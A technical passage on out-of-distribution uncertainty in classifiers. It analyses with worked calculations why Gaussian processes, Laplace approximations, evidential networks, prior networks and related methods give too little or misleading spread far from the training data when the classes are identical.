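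Each point contributes 15 units of information about the slope in any direction, as in the previous section, so 10,000 points contribute 150,000. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 adds one more. The posterior standard deviation of the slope is therefore 1/√150,001, or 0.0026, and that of the logit is 0.0026 times the distance from the origin. If the fitted slope is zero, the mean probability is one half everywhere, and the spread grows as follows.

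| Distance from the origin | Standard deviation of the logit | Spread of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 850 | 2.2 | 0.33 |

Near the centre, the spread is a quarter of the logit's standard deviation, because the sigmoid has a slope of ¼ at zero. The value at r = 850 comes from integrating numerically over the logit. Adding an intercept with its own wide prior raises the logit's standard deviation at r = 10 from 0.026 to 0.033, but hardly changes it at r = 850.

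This is the desired pattern, though the spread grows slowly. At r = 100, the spread is the same as a uniform prior would give after about 60 evenly split labels, even though there are no labels nearby. It reaches 0.289, the spread of the uniform distribution, only at about r = 650. The prior requires the logit to be a straight line, so labels near the centre constrain it everywhere. With ten million training points, the spread at r = 850 would be only 0.017.

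The fitted slope is also noise, so the mean far from the data is one half only on average over many training sets. If the slope is one standard error from zero, which is typical, the mean at r = 850 is 0.78 in one direction and 0.22 in the opposite direction, with a spread of 0.26 in both. The correct logit is then one posterior standard deviation from the fitted one, so the stated uncertainty is reasonable. Ordinary logistic regression with the same slope would output 0.90 with no spread.

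The result depends on keeping the prior wide. A common alternative is to tune the prior to the data by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all functions in the prior. The best prior variance for the weights is then approximately the mean square of the two fitted weights minus their squared standard error, or zero if that difference is negative. When the classes are identical, the difference is negative for 63% (1 − 1/e) of training sets, however large they are. In those cases the tuned prior rules out any slope, and the spread is zero at every distance.

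### Gaussian processes and the vanishing output variance

A Gaussian process does not restrict the logit to a straight line. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called a Gaussian kernel, the logit at each input has a normal prior with mean 0 and the same variance, the output variance. The logits at two inputs a distance d apart have correlation

exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. For a length scale of 8, the correlation is 0.88 at a distance of 4 and about 0.000004 at a distance of 40. Labels therefore have almost no influence on distant logits, which keep their prior mean and variance. The mean probability there is one half, and the spread depends only on the output standard deviation.

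| Output standard deviation | Spread far from the data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 |

A value of about 1.7 would match the 0.289 of the uniform distribution.

Identical classes pose no special difficulty for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. In regression, its posterior variance depends on where the training inputs are but not on the observed values, as Karvonen and Oates (2026) point out in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*. In classification, the labels do affect the variance, but far from the data the prior still determines it.

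Tuning gives the labels much more influence. Grefsrud and colleagues started with an output variance of 2 and a length scale of 8, and their software optimised both. On dataset B, the tuned variance fell only from 1.87 with 250 points to 1.63 with 10,000, because the classes differ and the logit has to vary to fit them. This variance also determines the spread far from the data, so the apparently sensible OOD spread on dataset B partly reflected how strongly the classes differed near the centre.

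#### Why coin-flip labels favour zero variance

As a simplified model of identical classes, suppose the support consists of ten regions with 1,000 labels each. The logit is constant within a region, and the ten logits are independent draws from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance v. Each label carries ¼ unit of information about its region's logit, so each fitted logit has an error variance of 4/1,000, or 0.004, and a total variance under the model of v + 0.004.

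When the classes are identical, all the true logits are zero, and noise alone gives the fitted logits a mean square of about 0.004. The error variance accounts for this, so the best v is close to zero, and it is exactly zero in 56% of training sets. In 95% of training sets, the tuned output standard deviation is below 0.06, which gives a spread of less than 0.015 far from the data. More labels reduce the error variance and bring the tuned value even closer to zero.

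For a typical training set, the marginal likelihood is about seven trillion times higher with a prior variance of zero than with a prior standard deviation of 2, but over 10,000 labels this is a difference of only 0.003 nats per label. Keeping the wide prior would increase the log loss on new points inside the support by even less, about 0.0005 nats per prediction. Tuning therefore removes all the ignorance outside the support for a negligible improvement inside it.

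The labels show that the logit hardly varies inside the support. Because one number controls variation both inside and outside the support, the model extrapolates this conclusion to places without data. This extrapolation is justified only if there are independent reasons to expect a constant frequency.

#### Maximum-likelihood theory

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove a related result for noise-free observations of a number. Let y be the list of differences between the n observations and the prior mean, and let K be the matrix of prior correlations between the training inputs. Maximising the likelihood over the output variance v and the length scale means minimising

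yᵀK⁻¹y / v + ln det K + n ln v

The first term measures how badly the prior fits the data, and the other two penalise a prior that allows too much variation. If the observations equal the prior mean, the first term is zero. The rest can fall without limit, either because v approaches zero or because the length scale grows until all correlations approach 1. The predictive variance approaches zero in both cases.

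If the observations all differ from the prior mean by the same nonzero amount, the best length scale is infinite and the model again predicts with no uncertainty. Two observations are enough for this to happen. Karvonen and Oates show that choosing the length scale by a standard form of cross-validation, or estimating the prior mean from the data, does not solve the problem.

Class labels are very noisy evidence about a logit, so these theorems do not apply directly to classification. Assuming noise does prevent the variance from reaching exactly zero when only the length scale is tuned. With an output variance of 1, an infinite length scale and noise variance δ², the remaining variance is

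1 / (1 + n/δ²)

When the probability is near one half, a label is roughly equivalent to observing the logit with noise variance 4. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives a variance of 0.0004, and the spread of the probability is 0.005 everywhere. Noise therefore removes the mathematical degeneracy, but the model is still almost certain of the probability at r = 700.

Tuning the output variance does help in other settings. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, prove that with noise-free data, a model tuned this way becomes "slowly" overconfident at worst, even if the kernel assumes the wrong degree of smoothness. Their result assumes that the training inputs eventually fill the region of interest, so it does not apply outside the support.

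#### Fixing or averaging over the variance

The simplest remedy is to fix the output variance at a value chosen for the unfamiliar region. Another is to put a prior on the variance, called a hyperprior, and average over the variance's posterior instead of selecting the best value. Karvonen and Oates prove that a hyperprior on the length scale keeps the estimated length scale finite if it makes large values sufficiently improbable, although they consider the approach rather arbitrary because the choice of hyperprior determines the estimate.

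Averaging over possible output standard deviations is not enough to keep the spread large far from the data. In the ten-region model, suppose that every output standard deviation between 0 and 2 is equally plausible at first. After 10,000 coin-flip labels, values near zero are so much more plausible that the average spread far away is only about 0.01. To keep it large, the hyperprior would have to exclude small values, or the model would need separate variances for familiar and unfamiliar regions. Either choice means deciding in advance how uncertain to be outside the support.

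#### The smoothness of the kernel

The RBF kernel has another weakness, even when all its settings are fixed. Its functions are so smooth that exact knowledge of one in a small region determines it everywhere. Karvonen and Oates therefore recommend against using the kernel by default. They prove that for n exact observations on a line segment of length D, the posterior variance anywhere on the segment is at most

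2(2D²/ℓ²)ⁿ / n!

if the prior variance is 1. It makes no difference where on the segment the observations lie. When D is ten length scales, this bound permits the full prior variance up to about 540 observations, but at 600 it is below 10⁻²⁶. With noisy observations the variance still tends to zero throughout any bounded region, but the theorem gives no rate.

For coin-flip labels, the effect is far too slow to explain the collapse in the experiment. With 10,000 points, an output standard deviation of 2 and a length scale of 8, the labels would typically reduce the logit's variance at r = 80 by less than one part in a hundred million. Tuning the output variance is enough to explain the collapse.

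Matérn kernels assume less smoothness, and with them the variance at an input can approach zero only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to it. Karvonen and Oates suggest a low-order Matérn kernel as a reasonable default. However, coin-flip labels would still drive a tuned output variance towards zero after switching kernels. The 2022 theorems about vanishing uncertainty are mainly about Matérn-type kernels.

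### Why the Dirichlet process mixture returns to its prior

Each component of the Dirichlet process mixture model has a weight, a normal distribution over the coordinates and its own frequency of class 1. The class probability at a given input is an average of these frequencies, weighted by the density each component contributes there.

Each component's frequency starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). A component with many training points has a well-determined frequency, while an empty one keeps the uniform prior. Empty components have very little weight, but some can be much wider than the occupied ones, which probably explains the model's behaviour far from the data.

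For example, suppose an occupied component has a standard deviation of 10 in each direction and a weight of almost 1, and an empty one has a standard deviation of 40 and a weight of 0.0001. At r = 10, the occupied component contributes about 100,000 times as much density. At r = 80, the empty one contributes about 67 million times as much, so the class probability there is a draw from the uniform distribution. Grefsrud and colleagues averaged over 1,200 posterior samples. That many uniform draws would have a mean of about one half and a standard deviation of about 0.289, which matches what they observed on identical classes.

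An empty component keeps its uniform prior whatever the labels are, so the model avoids the Gaussian process's failure. Its prior for the class frequency is also explicit, so a user can check the answer against it. Grefsrud and colleagues tried four Beta priors on their main datasets, with both parameters equal to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2, and found that the spread far from the data roughly matched the value each prior implies.

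The mean matched less well. On overlapping classes, the OOD probability of class 1 drifted from one half towards 1 under all four priors as the training set grew. Checks on the sampling algorithm found no fault. Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that the cause may be numerical errors, a flaw in the mathematical framework, or the dominance of class 1 in the tails.

The last possibility would not necessarily be an error. If a wide component contains mostly class 1 points from the tail, it can outweigh the empty components further out, and the model then extrapolates the tail's pattern. But this extrapolation should reduce the spread, and the spread rose on dataset A, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

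The same mechanism could affect identical classes in larger samples. If a wide component with 100 evenly split labels dominated at r = 700, the spread there would be 0.049 instead of 0.289. The experiment stopped at 2,000 points, so it does not rule this out.

### The function-space prior of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, which implies a prior over the functions it can represent, called its function-space prior. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for most networks, so practitioners approximate it. D'Angelo and Henning argue that exact inference would not fix a lack of OOD uncertainty, because common architectures imply unsuitable function-space priors.

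The analysis relied on the result that an infinitely wide network with suitable random weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. Inference is exact if the labels are treated as numbers. On a two-dimensional dataset drawn from two normal distributions, the uncertainty from an RBF kernel was low where points were dense and high elsewhere. The uncertainty from an infinitely wide ReLU network followed the density of the data much less closely.

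The difference has two causes. An RBF kernel gives every input the same prior variance, and nearby training points reduce it more than distant ones. The prior variance of a ReLU network changes from place to place, and its correlations did not behave like a measure of distance. D'Angelo and Henning also sampled the weights of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally demanding method, and found much the same uncertainty as in the infinite networks. A network with cosine activations, whose kernel resembles the RBF kernel, performed much better than the ReLU network.

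They also found that two priors over the weights of the same network could fit the data well and still give very different uncertainties elsewhere. The marginal likelihood is not a reliable way to choose between priors for this purpose. In their experiment with periodic data, it averaged −23.5 nats for the periodic kernel and −27.6 for the RBF kernel, so it favoured the periodic kernel, whose uncertainty did not increase far from the data.

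### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to a network after ordinary training. It replaces the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The covariance of this distribution is the inverse of the curvature of the loss, including the contribution from the prior, so the weights can vary more in directions where the loss is flatter.

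If the resulting logit has mean t and variance v, the predicted probability is approximately

σ( t / √(1 + πv/8) )

The probability is therefore one half at exactly the inputs where the original network's output was one half, so the predicted classes do not change. In a ReLU network, both t and √v grow in proportion to distance far from the data, so their ratio approaches a constant. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this to prove that confidence far from the data stays below a limit less than 1. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough for this result, and amounts to Bayesian logistic regression on the features computed by the earlier layers.

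When the two classes are identical, the Laplace approximation has an advantage over ensembles and dropout. Even if training sets all the last layer's weights to zero, which would leave dropout with no spread, the approximation still gives those weights a covariance. This is because the curvature of the loss depends on the features and the predicted probabilities. As long as some features keep growing with distance from the data, the logit's variance grows too, and the predicted probability spreads more widely around a mean of one half.

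The confidence limit is less reassuring for classes that differ. In the straight-line model, the limit is approximately σ(1.6 × slope / standard error). If the slope is one standard error from zero, as is typical for identical classes, the limit is 0.83. If it is five standard errors from zero, which would be common for classes that really differ, the limit is 0.9997.

The width of the prior is also a choice. Kristiadi and colleagues show that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, and that predictions approach those of the original network as the variance approaches zero. People often tune this variance after training, for instance on validation data. When the classes are identical, validation loss barely depends on the variance, because the mean probability is close to one half for any variance. In the straight-line model with 10,000 training points, the largest possible improvement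 in validation loss is about 0.0001 nats, too small to detect with 5,000 validation points. Tuning by marginal likelihood would instead tend to drive the prior variance to zero, as it does for the Gaussian process.

The later paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the confidence limit by adding an independent Gaussian process to the trained network's logit. The process has zero mean and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, as if the network had infinitely many more ReLU units spread across the input space. The logit's standard deviation then grows faster than its mean, so the predicted probability approaches one half.

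The added variance is negligible near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie. If it adds a standard deviation of 0.01 to the logit at r = 10, it adds 0.32 at r = 100 and 7.8 at r = 850. This variance does not depend on the labels, so it remains even when the classes are identical. Very far out, however, the spread approaches 0.5, which means near-certainty that the class frequency is either 0 or 1. That resembles Miss Julie's mismatch more than the strangers' match. The method also measures distance from the origin, so it would not detect a gap in the middle of the data.

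*FSP-Laplace* (2024) combines a Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process prior on the network's function, so that a user can state beliefs about outputs instead of weights. It works best where people can express what they know as a kernel, as in some scientific problems. It also performed well on images, but it is still unclear how to find good function-space priors for such high-dimensional inputs. D'Angelo and Henning point out that earlier methods of this kind enforce the prior only on a set of inputs chosen in advance. For the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, the user would have to include them in that set, which is much like supplying OOD examples for training.

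## Ignorance as a quantity the network is trained to output

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian methods compute the spread from a collection of functions, but a single network can output it directly. The network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution for two classes, or the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution for several. One pass through the network then gives both a probability and a measure of ignorance, and takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

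Training is the difficult part because the data contain labels but no correct spreads. The loss therefore has to determine the spread that the network learns. When the two classes are identical, we can calculate which spread each loss favours.

### Beta parameters in place of a probability

Suppose the network outputs Beta(a, b), with a for class 1 and b for class 2. The predicted probability of class 1 is a/(a + b). In evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, each parameter is 1 plus a non-negative output that represents evidence for the class.

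Prior networks output the same kind of distribution. Malinin and Gales wanted it to peak sharply near certainty for clear inputs, peak sharply at the center for inputs that fit several classes, and be flat for out-of-distribution inputs. For two identical classes, this behavior matches the target set out earlier for a uniform prior.

Ordinary cross-entropy cannot train a network to do this because it depends only on the mean of the Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5000, 5000) each have a loss of ln 2 for either label. Both methods therefore change the loss.

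### What evidential training favours

Evidential losses average over the whole Beta distribution instead of scoring its mean. Let Q be the distribution that the network outputs at an input where the true frequency of class 1 is p, and let ν be a value drawn from Q. The expected cross-entropy is

E[−p ln ν − (1 − p) ln(1 − ν)]

Because −ln is convex, this average is never lower than the loss at the mean of Q. Any spread in Q raises the average, so the best Q puts all its probability on a single value. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that this happens at every sample size. After one coin toss that lands heads, the best Q puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads.

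To prevent this, evidential methods add a penalty of λ times the KL divergence of Q from the uniform distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the result. Apart from a constant, the penalised loss equals λ times the KL divergence of Q from

Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1 − p)/λ)

so this distribution is the only minimiser. It is also what Bayes' theorem would give under a uniform prior after 1/λ labels, a share p of them in class 1. The network thus learns to report 1/λ labels at every input, however many it has seen. For identical classes, p is one half and both parameters equal 1 + 1/(2λ).

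| λ | Distribution for identical classes | Implied number of labels | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 10 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 100 | 0.049 |
| 0.001 | Beta(501, 501) | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | Beta(5001, 5001) | 10,000 | 0.005 |

Shen and colleagues show that several published losses with different motivations lead to this same minimiser. When they trained such networks on increasing amounts of image data, test accuracy rose, but the mutual information on test images stayed almost constant.

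#### Penalising only the wrong class

The evidential network that Grefsrud and colleagues tested had a different penalty, which applies only to evidence for the wrong class. Before calculating the KL divergence, this version resets the parameter of the correct class to 1. If the network outputs Beta(a, a), the penalty is the divergence of Beta(1, a) from the uniform distribution, which is ln a − 1 + 1/a. For large a, the expected cross-entropy is about ln 2 + 1/(4a). The total is therefore

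ln 2 + 1/(4a) + λ(ln a − 1 + 1/a)

and setting its derivative to zero gives a = 1 + 1/(4λ). An expected squared error in place of the cross-entropy gives almost the same result. With λ = 0.0002, the best output is about Beta(1251, 1251), which has a spread of 0.01. This is half the implied number of labels that the full penalty would give, but the number still has nothing to do with the data.

This result depends on averaging the loss over Q. If the first term used only the mean, it would be ln 2 for every a, and even the smallest penalty would reduce the evidence to zero. The network would then output a spread of 0.289 even where it had thousands of labels.

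A nearly fixed concentration may also explain an odd result from the larger experiment on overlapping classes, where the average spread from evidential learning rose as the training set grew. At a fixed concentration, the spread is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the mean. Small training sets tend to produce overconfident means near 0 or 1, which make the spread too small. More data would correct the means and so raise the spread.

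#### Matching λ to the data

One remedy is to lower λ as the data set grows. For N tosses of a single coin, λ = 1/N gives exactly the Bayesian answer, Beta(1 + s, 1 + N − s), where s is the number of heads. Bengs and colleagues mention a decreasing λ but object that something external would then control the network's uncertainty.

A single λ also cannot be right everywhere on the plane. In the earlier example with 10,000 training points, a ring at r = 4 contained about 1,346 labels and a ring at r = 20 contained 11. The correct spreads require λ to be 1/1,346 at r = 4 and 1/11 at r = 20. Setting λ this way requires already knowing how many labels bear on each input, which is what the network was supposed to estimate.

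### Why the same spread appears far from the data

When the two classes are identical, the best Beta parameters are the same at every input in the support. The simplest way for a network to produce them is to set its last-layer weights to zero and use only the offsets, which do not depend on the input. It then outputs the same Beta distribution at r = 10 and r = 1,000. With λ = 0.0002 and the wrong-class penalty, the spread is 0.01 at both distances, which matches the near-zero spread that Grefsrud and colleagues observed far from the data.

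Even if the classes differed, the network would not necessarily learn to vary its concentration with the input. Under the full KL penalty, the best concentration is 2 + 1/λ for every class frequency, so varying it never lowers the loss.

The loss also does little to prevent such variation. If the network outputs the logarithm of the evidence for each class, and both logarithms have the same slope of 0.01 in some direction, the mean stays at one half. For the identical classes in the experiment, with λ = 0.0002, this slope raises the average loss by only about 0.0000006 nats, less than a thousandth of the increase from the same slope in a logit. Yet at r = 1,000, the evidence would be 22,000 times larger in one direction and 22,000 times smaller in the opposite one, giving spreads of 0.00007 and 0.28 respectively. Even a correct answer far from the data would therefore be due to chance in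 initialisation and training.

### Prior networks and the direction of the KL divergence

Prior networks learn from an explicit target distribution for every training example. With a target strength of 100, the target is Beta(101, 1) for a class 1 label and Beta(1, 101) for a class 2 label. Training also uses OOD examples, whose target is the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1).

When the classes are identical, each familiar input is equally likely to have either target, but the network can produce only one output for it. That output depends on the direction of the KL divergence in the loss.

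Malinin and Gales used the forward direction, D(target‖output). Minimising its average fits one Beta distribution to an equal mixture of the two targets, which has one peak near 0 and another near 1. The best symmetric fit matches the mixture's average of ln ν, −2.60, and is about Beta(0.21, 0.21).

Malinin and Gales adopted the reverse direction, D(output‖target), in a later paper. It averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities themselves, so each class receives half of the target strength and the best output is Beta(51, 51). The evidential loss gives the same result for λ = 0.01, and Shen and colleagues prove that the two losses are equivalent for familiar inputs.

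| Input and loss | Distribution | Spread | Mutual information (nats) | Differential entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, forward KL | Beta(0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.457 | −1.9 |
| Familiar, reverse KL | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | 0.005 | −1.6 |
| OOD target, either loss | Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.193 | 0 |

For a familiar input that is equally likely to belong to either class, the forward loss therefore produces the opposite of the sharp central distribution that Malinin and Gales wanted. The result resembles Miss Julie's mismatch, in which one side is almost sure to win but nobody knows which. The spread is larger for these inputs than for OOD ones. Only differential entropy puts the two in the intended order, because it is lower for two tall peaks than for a flat distribution.

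One of Malinin and Gales' own results fits this calculation. They trained a prior network on handwritten digits and tested whether it could recognise characters from other alphabets as OOD. On clean images, both mutual information and differential entropy gave areas under the ROC curve above 0.99. They then added strong noise to the images during training and testing, which made the digits hard to tell apart. The area for differential entropy was still 0.998, but for mutual information it fell to 0.223, so the digits usually had higher mutual information than the unfamiliar characters. The task had ten classes and slightly different targets, so the match is only qualitative. Malinin and Gales took the result as a reason to prefer differential entropy, but it also suggests that the network had not learned the sharp central distribution.

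#### What OOD examples add

When two classes are identical, training on OOD examples with the reverse loss can teach the network to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs near those examples. Training towards uniform outputs failed because the target was the same for both kinds of input. With the reverse loss, the targets are Beta(51, 51) for familiar inputs and Beta(1, 1) for unfamiliar ones, which have the same mean but different spreads. The user still has to choose the concentration near the data, and the result still depends on the OOD examples.

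Detection also seems to depend on details of the network. Shen and colleagues trained a reverse-KL prior network with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the OOD examples. Mutual information gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.740 when they tested the network on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) reported 0.978 with the same three collections in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*. Shen and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in the literature to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the other images in a batch, and found that removing it improved detection.

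### Overlap among many classes

With more classes, even the reverse loss separates ambiguity from ignorance less clearly, because the classes that overlap share the target strength. If two classes overlap completely, a strength of 100 gives each a parameter of 51, compared with 1 for an OOD input. If 100 classes overlap completely, each parameter is only 2. The mutual information is then 0.23 nats for familiar inputs and 0.42 for the flat OOD target, a ratio of less than 2, compared with about 40 for two classes.

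Nandy and colleagues identified this dilution and proposed replacing the flat target distribution for OOD inputs. They train the network to output parameters well below 1 on these inputs, which puts the probability near the corners, where one class is almost certain. With two classes, the distribution has one peak near 0 and another near 1.

They found that lowering the OOD target in the reverse-KL loss gave uncontrolled parameter values. The exact minimum is still at the target, so the difficulty must lie in the optimisation. They instead combine ordinary cross-entropy with a term that raises every logit on familiar inputs and lowers every logit on OOD inputs. Their example logits are 5 for familiar inputs and −5 for OOD inputs. For two identical classes, these would give Beta(148, 148) on familiar inputs, with a spread of 0.03, and Beta(0.007, 0.007) on OOD inputs, with a spread of 0.50.

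The gap is large and in the right direction, but the OOD output again resembles the mismatch rather than the strangers' match. The network would detect OOD inputs well, but its second-order distribution would be misleading.

Most of the measured improvement came from the new loss, not the two-peaked target. Nandy and colleagues also trained a version of their network that keeps a flatter OOD output. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve with mutual information as the score.

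| Familiar and OOD test images | Earlier reverse-KL loss | New loss, flatter OOD output | New loss, two-peaked OOD output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The two-peaked target also reverses the meaning of differential entropy. On the last pair of datasets, differential entropy gave an area under the curve of only 0.035, so a user who followed Malinin and Gales' advice would have rated almost every OOD image safer than the familiar ones.

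### Can a loss reward an honest spread?

The failures so far involve particular losses, so a better loss might still exist. In 2022, Bengs and colleagues used repeated tosses of a coin to define two minimal requirements for such a loss. First, as tosses accumulate, the average uncertainty of the best-fitting distribution must never rise and must fall at some point. Second, in the limit, the distribution must concentrate at the coin's true frequency of heads.

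A loss without a penalty fails because it gives complete certainty from the first toss. Bengs and colleagues also argued that a large λ prevents the distribution from ever converging on the truth, and that a small enough λ has the same effect as no penalty. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0 when it is −∞. With the correct value, complete certainty carries an infinite penalty for any positive λ, so the claim about small values is false. The claim about large values extends to every positive λ, however small, because the distribution stops narrowing at the equivalent of 1/λ labels.

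In the 2022 paper's simulations, the spread shrank as the data grew instead of staying constant. With a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. That is about 1.6 bits per tenfold increase in data, close to the 1.66 bits expected from ordinary Bayesian updating. The simulations therefore appear to have applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, which makes it work much like an ordinary prior, whereas the paper's formula applies it to every label.

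#### A general limit for single labels

Cross-entropy encourages a model to report its actual belief about ordinary probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* whether any loss could do the same for second-order beliefs.

A short calculation shows why this does not carry over to second-order distributions. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting distribution R when the label is y. A model whose belief has mean m expects class 1 with probability m, so its expected loss is

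m L(R, 1) + (1 − m) L(R, 2)

The expected loss on a single label depends on the belief's mean but not on its spread. Every report therefore has the same expected loss under a Beta(1, 1) belief as under a Beta(5000, 5000) belief, so no loss on single labels can make the actual belief the only best report in both cases. Minimising such a loss can reward a report for matching the belief's mean, but not for matching its spread.

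The theorem in the 2023 paper goes further, and part of it is too strong. It states that for continuous losses that always fall as the mean probability of the correct label rises, an honest report cannot be even one of several that minimize the expected loss. For two classes, squared error applied to the mean is a counterexample. It meets the theorem's condition, and an honest report always achieves the lowest expected loss, as does every other report with the same mean. The theorem's other case covers many losses with a penalty that pulls reports towards the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases do not cover every possible loss.

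#### Learning a spread from other networks

The limit does not apply if the training data include a second-order distribution for the network to imitate. Distillation provides one by training a network to reproduce the varied outputs of many others. Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks on random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and then trained a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fitted their predictions. The single network's mutual information fell as the amount of data grew, unlike that of the evidential networks they tested.

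The learned spread still depends on how much the other networks vary. If each is trained on a random 80% of the data, drawn without repeats, averages over these subsets vary only half as much as averages over new datasets of the original size. For identical classes with 10,000 labels and one shared frequency, the subsets would give a spread of about 0.0025 instead of 0.005, which is the spread expected from 40,000 labels.

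Distillation is also unlikely to determine the spread far from the data, because the single network learns to imitate the ensemble only at training inputs. If the classes are identical, the ensemble members' predictions vary slightly around one half throughout the support, and the simplest way to imitate them is again to output the same narrow distribution at any distance from the data.

### Good detection on an arbitrary scale

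OOD detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs tend to have lower concentrations than familiar ones, so a practitioner might not care whether the concentration represents a number of labels. Evidential networks often meet this requirement. Shen and colleagues tested the original method of Sensoy and colleagues with two collections of familiar images. The areas under the ROC curve for mutual information were as follows.

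| Familiar images | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The results are good on CIFAR-10 but much worse on CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty. They compare the concentration to an energy score, which other researchers calculate from the overall level of the logits and train to differ between familiar and OOD examples. Detection hardly changed when Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the parameters.

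The choice of λ shows how much the two uses differ. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as Shen and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. Someone tuning λ for detection would therefore choose 0.0001, and the network would output the equivalent of 10,000 labels for every familiar input.

Success on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence that detection of unfamiliar inputs would work with identical classes. Almost every CIFAR-10 image clearly belongs to one class, so the network has to recognise features of that class before it raises the corresponding parameter. Unfamiliar images tend to lack those features, as Pearce and colleagues argued for ordinary classifiers, so the concentration would be lower. Identical classes have no distinguishing features, and the output that fits them best is a constant, which requires no features. The mechanism that probably makes detection work on photographs would then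 be missing.

Shen and colleagues found similar results when they trained several methods on three clusters of points in a plane. A network that relied on the evidential loss alone could not distinguish the region with data from the regions without it, even though the three classes differed. The methods that succeeded used either OOD examples or an estimate of the density of the training data.

### Supplying the counts as labels

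If class labels cannot determine the concentration, a direct solution is to train the concentration on the number of relevant examples. Wang (2026) tested this in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, using the text of *Moby-Dick*. A small network predicted the next character, out of 48 possibilities, from the previous eight. Wang could count exactly how often each eight-character context occurred in the training chapters, which contained about 500,000 different contexts.

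The usual evidential design, in which every parameter is at least 1, links concentration to confidence. To give one of 48 characters a probability of 99%, the concentration must be at least 4,700, even if the context appeared only once in training. Wang's main design removes this link by using separate outputs for the mean and the concentration. The network can then represent a confident prediction based on little evidence, but an ordinary loss does not require it to do so.

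Wang added a second loss that compared the concentration with the true count. It applied to 80% of the contexts, and the other 20% tested whether the network generalized. Many of the test comparisons used pairs of contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, where one context had occurred at most twice in training and the other at least 20 times. The table compares three networks, with results for each averaged over five training runs. The rank correlation is between concentration and count, controlling for confidence.

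| Measure on contexts without count labels | Standard evidential design | Separate outputs, evidential loss | Separate outputs, count labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the count | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Pairs in which the more common context had the higher concentration | 55% | 53% | 82% |
| Area under the ROC curve for detecting unseen contexts | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The concentration tracked the amount of training data usefully only when the network was trained on explicit count labels. An ordinary network's entropy was no better than chance at detecting unseen contexts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.49. Separating the two outputs did not help by itself, which is the point of Wang's title.

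Even with count labels, the concentration gave a rough ranking of contexts by count, not an accurate estimate of each count. Predicting the same typical count for every context gave a smaller average error on a logarithmic scale (0.30, against 0.58 for the concentration), because most contexts are rare. Looking up each context in the training text would also detect unseen contexts perfectly.

The concentration was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Wang sorted predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate as the less certain ones were added. This average was 0.515 when sorting by concentration and 0.283 when sorting by entropy. About 56% of the errors occurred in contexts the network had seen, where the next character could still be ambiguous. These results do not count against the concentration as a measure of ignorance, since a fair coin that the network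 has seen many times should also have a high concentration and a high error rate.

Wang's correlations and pairs used only contexts in which the same character followed at least 90% of the time, so they show that the concentration can separate well-supported from poorly supported confidence, but not how it behaves when two characters are about equally likely to come next. The experiment also used only one novel and one kind of small network.

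On the plane, a user would first have to decide how close a training point must be to count, as with the width of the rings. Posterior networks build in that decision by calculating the concentration from an estimated density of the training data.

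## Ignorance measured by distance from the training data

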